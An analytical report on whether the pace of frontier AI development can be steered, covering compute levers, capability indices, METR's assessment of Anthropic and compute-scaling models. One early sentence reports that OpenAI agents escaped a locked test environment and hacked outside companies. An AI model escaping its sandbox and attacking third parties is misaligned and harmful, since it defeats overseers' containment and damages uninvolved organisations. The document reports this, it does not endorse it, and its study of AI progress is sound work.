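# Can the Pace of Frontier AI Development Be Steered? The Evidence

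## What it would mean to steer the pace of AI

The pace of frontier AI development is how fast the world's most capable AI systems improve, including systems the public can't use. A lever is anything people could change that might alter the pace, such as a trade rule, a budget, the supply of chips or a company's decision to wait. Governments and companies have used several levers since 2022, but people still dispute whether any of them changed when a new capability first appeared.

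The question became urgent in 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that in July agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development.

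### How a frontier model comes about

The first things a frontier AI developer needs are chips and electricity. A frontier model is a large neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, and developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train it and run it for customers. The industry calls this computing power compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the chips OpenAI used drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and estimates that their computing power grew about seventeenfold. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at only 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, so if one of them cut back, somebody else could rent the chips.

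OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and companies that have signed them need the revenue that better models bring.

Researchers spend most of their compute on experiments. They try out ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% went to the final training of models it released. For Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their finances before listing on the stock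 market, the shares were about 12% and 23%. These estimates are very uncertain, but a rule that limited only the final training run would leave most of the research unrestricted.

The final run starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and is particularly affected by policies that restrict compute or data. Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. It uses less compute but a lot of human labour, and developers alternate it with testing until the model meets their specification. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, so pretraining is less of a bottleneck than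 before.

AI companies usually use a finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, put the interval at weeks to months. Much of this internal use now consists of building the next model. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code.

The levers act at different points along this chain.

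| Lever | Where it acts | What it changes first |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Chips | The compute available in the target country |
| Shortages of chips, memory or electricity | Chips and electricity | How fast developers can expand |
| Booms and collapses in funding | Money | Chip orders and hiring |
| Compute cap (a ceiling on the share of a company's compute that may go to research on greater capability) | Experiments | How many ideas researchers can test |
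| A company's pause in pretraining | Pretraining | The date of that company's next model |
| Waiting period (a set time during which a new model may not help to improve later ones) | Use inside the company | How much help researchers get from their newest model |
| Government review before release | Release | The date on which outsiders get the model |

Progress in one input to AI development can undermine a limit on another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year. If that rate holds, after two years a fixed cap on training compute will allow models that would have needed about nine times as much compute at the start.

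### Four effects that go by one name

People who want to slow AI down do not all want the same thing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as delaying the time at which AI of a given capability is developed. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses it to mean choosing how fast development proceeds, and complains that no one knows what the word means in practice. Much of the confusion goes away once we distinguish between delaying one developer, delaying the whole frontier, delaying release, and changing the lasting rate of progress.

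A delay to one developer need not delay the frontier. If a company in third place loses a year, the frontier advances as before. If the leader stops, the delay to the frontier depends on how soon a rival catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, defines each firm's capability as the sum of its past speeds and the frontier as the higher of the two capabilities. Suppose the leader halts for six months and its rival, moving at the usual speed, needs two months to reach the point where the leader stopped. The frontier is then delayed by only two months. In general, the delay equals the length of the halt or the rival's catch-up time, whichever is shorter.

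Catch-up times are therefore crucial, and they seem to be short. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead. It adds that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier halted. The catch-up time may exceed the lead because followers rely on the leader, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can bring a follower closer to the frontier but cannot by itself advance it.

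Delaying a model's release is also different from slowing development. If a government holds back a finished model for a month, the public can't use it during that month, but the developer's own researchers can. The delay may slow development indirectly, since the company earns less without a new product to sell and its rivals have no new model to distil, but it doesn't by itself set the frontier back a month.

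Finally, a one-off delay differs from a lower rate of progress. If the frontier improves steadily, a single two-month stop at the outset leaves it two months behind where it would have been, while a permanent 20% cut in the rate of growth leaves it further behind over time.

| Capability the frontier would have reached in | Arrives after a two-month stop in | Arrives with 20% slower growth in |
|---|---|---|
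| Month 8 | Month 10 | Month 10 |
| Month 12 | Month 14 | Month 15 |
| Month 24 | Month 26 | Month 30 |
| Month 36 | Month 38 | Month 45 |

The stop delays every milestone by two months, while the slower rate divides the time to each milestone by 0.8. The two are hard to tell apart for most of the first year, but a milestone otherwise due at the end of the third year arrives two months late under the stop and nine months late under the slower rate. A short pause acts like the stop, and its effect may even shrink if chips and ideas accumulate during it. A lasting restriction on chips or research compute acts more like the 20% cut, at least as long as developers find no way around it.

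### Inevitable or contingent?

The strong inevitability claim is that no realistic action by a government, company or funder would much change the date at which any given AI capability first exists. The contingency claim is that funding, input costs, rules and individual decisions move that date by years. Both claims are about how much the date can be moved, while many of the essays in this debate are about something vaguer.

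In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) come closest to the strong claim. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and they argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever it chooses. Their main evidence is how often separate inventors reach the same result at about the same time. But they concede that barriers can delay a technology, so the essay is mostly about which technologies humanity ends up with, and much less about when. Their one dated AI example does not clearly support them either. They estimate that the compute for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. That two-year gap is short in the history of invention but long in an industry where Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "very substantial".

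On the other side, Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to treating a temporary delay as no delay at all. Grace thinks that people make real choices about technology and that the economic forces pushing them are weaker than most assume. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, likewise argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, and therefore the direction of technology. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, points to choices that sped AI up: Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although few people there expected it to succeed. Drago concludes from experts' shortened forecasts that general intelligence is now decades closer. This overstates the evidence, because a change in forecasts does not show what would have happened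 without those choices. Drago's objection that the inevitability thesis is unfalsifiable is stronger. If its defenders can say that any technology that came late could not have mattered much, no case could count against them.

Several positions lie in between. One is that the pace can be raised but not lowered. This makes sense if the frontier is whatever the best developer has, because one company can push it forward alone, while a lasting slowdown needs everyone near the front to take part. Barnett and colleagues hold something like this view when they write that the only real choice is to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. Another position is that followers can be slowed but not the leader, in which case export controls would work against China but would not slow the frontier. Amodei takes a third position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a stop or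 pause "infeasible and undesirable" but still argues for going slower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that a lever delayed a capability by six months compares the date the capability arrived with the date it would have arrived had nobody pulled the lever. The second date cannot be observed, and estimating this counterfactual is the central difficulty of the subject. Chips, money, methods and rules all change at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one lever. People also respond to a lever, for example by finding methods that need fewer chips when chips run short, so a lever can have a large effect on an input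 but a small effect on capability. Even the actual date is often uncertain, because companies disclose little about models they use only in-house.

For example, in late 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued its research. A run that starts in January can use what the researchers have learned since November, so the model may come later but be better. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Checking it would require the model that Anthropic would have trained in November, which does not exist.

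The strongest available evidence comes from natural experiments, in which some event affects one group of developers but not another, and the unaffected group is used to estimate what would have happened without the event. Chip export controls are the obvious candidate, since they restrict Chinese developers and leave American ones free to buy. The comparison is weaker when the groups affect each other. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because there would be less to distil or steal. A deeper limit is that a natural experiment can show how a lever affected some developers relative to others, but not how it affected the frontier as a whole, because there is no second frontier to compare.

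The next kind of evidence is a break in a trend. Using it means assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued, and whether a break appears at all can depend on whose measure one uses. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own documentation for its Mythos 5 model suggested a new, steeper trend in 2026, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

Company statements are often the only evidence that an event happened, but they are weaker evidence of its effects. Anthropic knows when it meant to start pretraining, and outsiders would not have known about the delay if Amodei had not announced it. But calling six weeks "very substantial" is a judgement about a counterfactual, made by someone with an interest in how the delay looks.

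Calibrated models rank lower still. Their builders choose equations, set the unknown quantities to match a few observations or expert guesses, and run the model with and without the lever. This always yields a counterfactual, but one that rests on assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) states that its calibrations describe an illustrative scenario and do not identify a causal relationship from observed outcomes. It fits its pause scenario to a 40% risk target that comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy. Two models may agree only because they were fitted to the same guess.

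Historical analogy is the weakest kind of evidence, because the conclusions depend so much on which cases one picks and how one reads them. For example, Grace lists nuclear weapons among the technologies that caution has held back, while Barnett and colleagues cite the same weapons as the best proof that nobody can hold back a technology that matters.

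## How the pace is measured, and how small a change can be detected

To find a break in a trend, researchers need a measure of AI capability that stays useful for several years. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, usually lasts one to three years, according to Epoch AI. After that, the best models score near the maximum, and their scores no longer show which is better. Most claims about the pace of AI therefore rest on two longer-lived measures, Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks and the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR bases on how long people need for a task.

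### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines the results of 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score. Few models have taken every test, so the method relies on overlaps: if several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use this equation:

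score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once, and the original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight-line rise in the best models' capability scores over time is a result rather than an assumption.

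The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them. In the scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that June, had the highest, at 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8).

One number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher than their overall capability would predict on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that includes images. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. Epoch doesn't score a model with fewer than four benchmark results, and models that a company keeps to itself usually lack public results, so the ECI mainly records when a capability reached the public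 rather than when it first existed.

### The time horizon

METR times skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length, measured by how long the professionals took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time.

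People often misread the time horizon, according to a METR note by one of the measure's main developers. It measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. The horizon also depends on the kind of task, and is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The estimates are imprecise too. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. The original set held only about 170 tasks, and METR had estimated how long most of the longer ones would take people instead of timing them.

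METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about this revision, reports that the estimated growth rate went from about 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months) to about tenfold a year (doubling roughly every three and a half months). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update for late 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

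The two measures track each other fairly closely. Ho and colleagues found that ECI-style capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By their formula, one ECI point on Epoch AI's present scale corresponds to a time horizon about 17% longer, and a doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about four and a half points.

### The bend of September 2024

The clearest change of pace on record began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models between March 2023 and February 2025. Scores also made a one-off jump at that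 release, when the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at about 132.6, a difference equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the bend on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each and compared how well they predicted later results. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the factor is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Perhaps developers had not trained their models for anything like it, though WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the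 bend.

Money and chips were growing in 2024 too, so the timing alone does not prove that a technical discovery caused the change. Better evidence comes from the half-year in which developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 137.6, two points above the old trend line but six below the new one. OpenAI had the same investors and worked under the same laws for both kinds of model, so a policy that raised the pace should have lifted both. Developers did need compute to exploit the discovery. The discovery also combined more reinforcement learning, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning, which all arrived within a few months, and Epoch AI doesn't separate their effects.

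The 2026 data continue the trend. Four models set new records between February and June, each within 1.6 points of the trend line. Measured from record to record, the frontier rose 12.6 points a year between December 2024 and December 2025, and 15 points a year from then until June 2026. The difference is well within the error. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by the end of August, when the trend line was about 2.5 points above its score. This is weak evidence of slowing, because the frontier went even longer without a record in the winter of 2024–25.

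### From points to months

Dividing a gap in points by the leader's rate of progress gives the lag in time. Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points. That gap is a lag of about seven months at 14 points a year, and would have been sixteen months at the old rate of 6 points a year. Epoch AI, however, reports an average lag of only four months.

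Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up, even though it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months.

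The last month probably arises because the frontier moves in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in this dataset, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. By the strict rule, it had matched the frontier as it stood until mid-November, so at the end of May it was 6.3 months behind. Dividing its gap of almost 8 points by 14 points a year gives 6.6 months.

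Six or seven months is the better estimate of how long a leader could stop before a rival caught up, since the rival would have to match the leader, not just come within the error bars. The actual gap may be even longer. Epoch AI notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune for, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. Estimates of China's lag depend on the same choices.

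### What METR found inside Anthropic

Unreleased models are the largest gap in the public measures, and METR got a partial look at them in 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

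METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's estimate on that index as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised by an overall figure near 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

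Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with so much of the speed-up. The remaining evidence also allows other interpretations. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Working from the published graph, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. The online note *Epoch AI* points out that AECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with public ones.

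When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Epoch AI's public scores suggest that Anthropic was also catching up. Its best score rose by 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by 22 points a year from then to June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. Over the same periods, the pace of the whole frontier rose from 15 points a year to 18, or only 1.2 times as fast. These ratios depend a good deal on the end points, but a company that moves from three points behind to first place can speed up much more than the frontier does.

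Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, objects that public models are the wrong place to look. Mowshowitz concedes that public models alone could support a single step at Mythos with no lasting change in the rate, but argues that the newer internal models rule that out. This is a fair point about Anthropic, but it leaves open how fast the whole frontier is moving, because nobody has published comparable data from inside the other companies.

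In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the doubling is real, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Capability grows through larger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, output grows only as the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra puts the required increase at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate is very sensitive to the square-root relationship, which is an assumption.

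The episode also shows how much a company's wording can matter. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

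### The smallest change that would show

Thirteen reasoning models set or extended the ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every seven or eight weeks on average. The longest gap was fifteen weeks, so a short stop between two records could look like an ordinary gap.

The scores add their own uncertainty. For early December 2026, Epoch AI's trend line is at 168.8, and its 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model runs from 165.2 to 175.0. To fall below that interval, a model would have to score more than 3.6 points under the trend line, which is about three months of progress. If the whole frontier were three months late, the next record would fall below the interval only about half the time. The delay would have to be around six months for the chance to reach four in five, on the rough assumption that the errors follow a bell curve.

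A year of later models might be just enough to reveal a lasting delay of two months, because the records' central scores have typically differed from the trend line by only about 1.2 points, or one month of progress. Large changes in pace are easier to detect. In tests on synthetic data, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The time horizon is a less precise measure. Its usual error is a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, which takes between three and a half and seven months depending on the growth rate used.

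| Change to the whole frontier | Shortfall in ECI points | Would it show? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day delay | 0.1 | No |
| One-month delay | 1.2 | No |
| Six-week delay | 1.6 | Very unlikely |
| Three-month delay | 3.5 | Perhaps, after a year of further releases |
| Six-month delay | 7 | Probably |
| 20% slower for a year | 2.8 | Unlikely by the end of that year |
| Half speed for a year | 7 | Probably |

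The effect of Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is well below the detection limit. Even if it held back the whole frontier for the full six weeks, the loss would be 1.6 points, and for the two or three days that the AI Futures Project estimates, it would be about a tenth of a point. Waiting periods of a few weeks and modest compute caps could also work as intended without being detected. So could a year-long stop by one company if a rival were only six weeks behind. Export controls could be easier to detect, through a widening gap between Chinese and American models.

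Epoch AI dates models by their release, so a long government review before release could make the public trend appear to slow even if development did not. Conversely, if AI assistance raises the underlying rate while a compute cap lowers it by as much, the ECI will keep rising at 14 points a year, and neither effect will be visible.

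## How far capability follows computing power

Most ways of steering the pace of AI development work by changing how much compute developers have, so their effect depends on how closely capability follows compute. More compute allows larger training runs, which produce better models even if the methods stay the same, and more experiments, which help researchers find better methods.

### A model driven by compute alone

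Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put both effects into one model. They measure capability by METR's 50% time horizon. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, A doubles. Researchers call A × C effective compute, and F is some smooth function that converts effective compute into a time horizon.

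The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional rate of improvement, E^λ / A^β. More experimental compute raises that rate, but the rate falls as methods get better, because ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects soon balance, and methods then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

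Together, the equations give the growth rate of the time horizon:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The last step assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and research compute grew at roughly constant rates, so in this model γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

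Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months. A twentyfold rise then takes 4.3 doublings, or about two and a half years. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes fourteen months and the same rise takes about five years. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if compute was growing fourfold a year, it would still double every year after the rate halved.

A one-off loss of compute causes less delay. If all developers permanently lost half their compute but then expanded at the old rate, the delay to later milestones in the model would eventually equal the time compute takes to double, which is seven or eight months if compute triples every year. If compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

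### A check on two model families

Testing the first equation requires models that differ in training compute but not in methods. Whitfill and colleagues used two such families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute.

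If γ is constant, the points for each family and benchmark should lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and all the lines should have the same slope. A shared slope explained most of the variation within these groups, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat short of the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

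The estimated γ is about 0.45, so doubling training compute with the same methods lengthens the time horizon by about 37%, and ten times the compute makes it nearly three times as long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger relationship, in which doubling compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to roughly doubling the time horizon. That figure comes from a comparison across many models, so it may partly reflect better methods in the models that had more compute.

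The check supports the first equation but does not test the second, which makes progress in methods depend on compute. It also covers only two model families, neither of which consists of reasoning models. Even after the adjustment, a slightly bending curve fitted the points better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. If returns to compute diminish in this way, a slowdown in compute slows progress more. In the forecast Whitfill and colleagues built on the model, the bend lengthens the delay in reaching week-long tasks from two years to seven.

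### The forecast, and what OpenAI has spent since

For that forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in September 2025 in *OpenAI’s $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–30 rate after 2030, and that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

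Models would then reach 50% reliability on tasks that take a person a month in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for 80% reliability, at seven years, because models reach that standard later and so more of the progress towards it comes after growth in compute slows.

OpenAI's spending has not followed the projection. In the third quarter of 2025, the company expected to burn $17 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. By December 2026 it was on track to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). OpenAI had raised its revenue forecasts in the meantime, so the increase in cash burn points to much higher spending.

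Plans for later years have grown as well. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a company presentation from July put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that the two figures may not cover the same things.

But higher spending does not remove the slowdown, because the forecast depends on how fast compute grows. In the early-2026 plan that The Decoder describes, training costs are $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $340 billion remains for 2028 to 2030. Spending would then double in 2027 but grow by only about 30% a year after that. The July plan may have raised spending in those later years, though the published totals don't show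 it. On present evidence, the 2025 projection was too low, but a slowdown towards the end of the decade is still plausible.

### The speed-up that compute growth does not explain

The model already fits recent data poorly. From 2024, METR's time horizons doubled about every three and a half months instead of every seven. If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, developers would have had to go from, say, tripling their compute every year to multiplying it by nine. But OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, only about tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from February 2026, also observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

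The speed-up also makes the forecast's starting point look dated. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months from there, it will reach 167 hours, a working month, around May 2027, earlier than both dates in the forecast.

A defender of the model could reply that developers changed how they used their compute. Before 2024 they used very little of it for reinforcement learning, so they could expand that share much faster than their total compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute, or about two years' growth if compute triples each year. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, progress should fall back to the old rate. But in June 2026, new models were still close to the steeper trend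 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Another explanation is that AI models have begun to do research work themselves. This would matter more for the argument, because Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave research labour out of their main model. They assume that compute is the constraint on progress in methods, which rules out an acceleration driven by AI systems doing research alone. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of the company's current speed-up, which suggests that labour can no longer be left out.

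In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff numbers grow slowly. If AI raised the effective amount of research labour tenfold in a year, the slowdown would be only about 25% under the same equation. But the equation assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for missing experiments, which is what people dispute.

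### Methods that work better at scale

Compute may also matter for a reason the model leaves out. In Y = F(A × C), a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much compute each improvement saved.

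Most of the changes reduced the compute needed only slightly, and their combined effect was smaller than the product of their separate effects. The main exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. A modern transformer needed about one-eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach a modest level of performance, and only 1/29 to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 2023 training budgets, at which the switch alone would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

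Improved methods could account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which save more at larger scale. At a small, fixed scale, a decade of progress might have reduced the compute needed only about twentyfold. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that become more valuable as developers add compute. If so, limits on compute would also slow progress in methods and make it harder for researchers to recognise a good method.

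*Algorithmic progress in language models (2024)*, which put the total saving at 22,000-fold, by contrast used statistical fits to published models that suggested such effects of scale were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of direct experiments, but these were very small, and Epoch AI points out that the team extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach's team also ran no experiments on training data and did not study reinforcement learning.

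In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gains from data appeared even at this small scale, which counts against the idea that nearly all progress depends on larger training runs. However, Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable at all, which a small-scale test can't show.

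These estimates affect how long a fixed limit on compute would stay effective. The common figure of a threefold gain each year is in the middle of a wide range.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small fixed scale | Pretraining methods | About 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining methods and data, at small scale | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
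| Gundlach and colleagues, growing scale | Pretraining methods | 2.1-fold | 4.4-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | About 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All progress that shows in time horizons | 3.5-fold | 12-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | About 10-fold | 100-fold |

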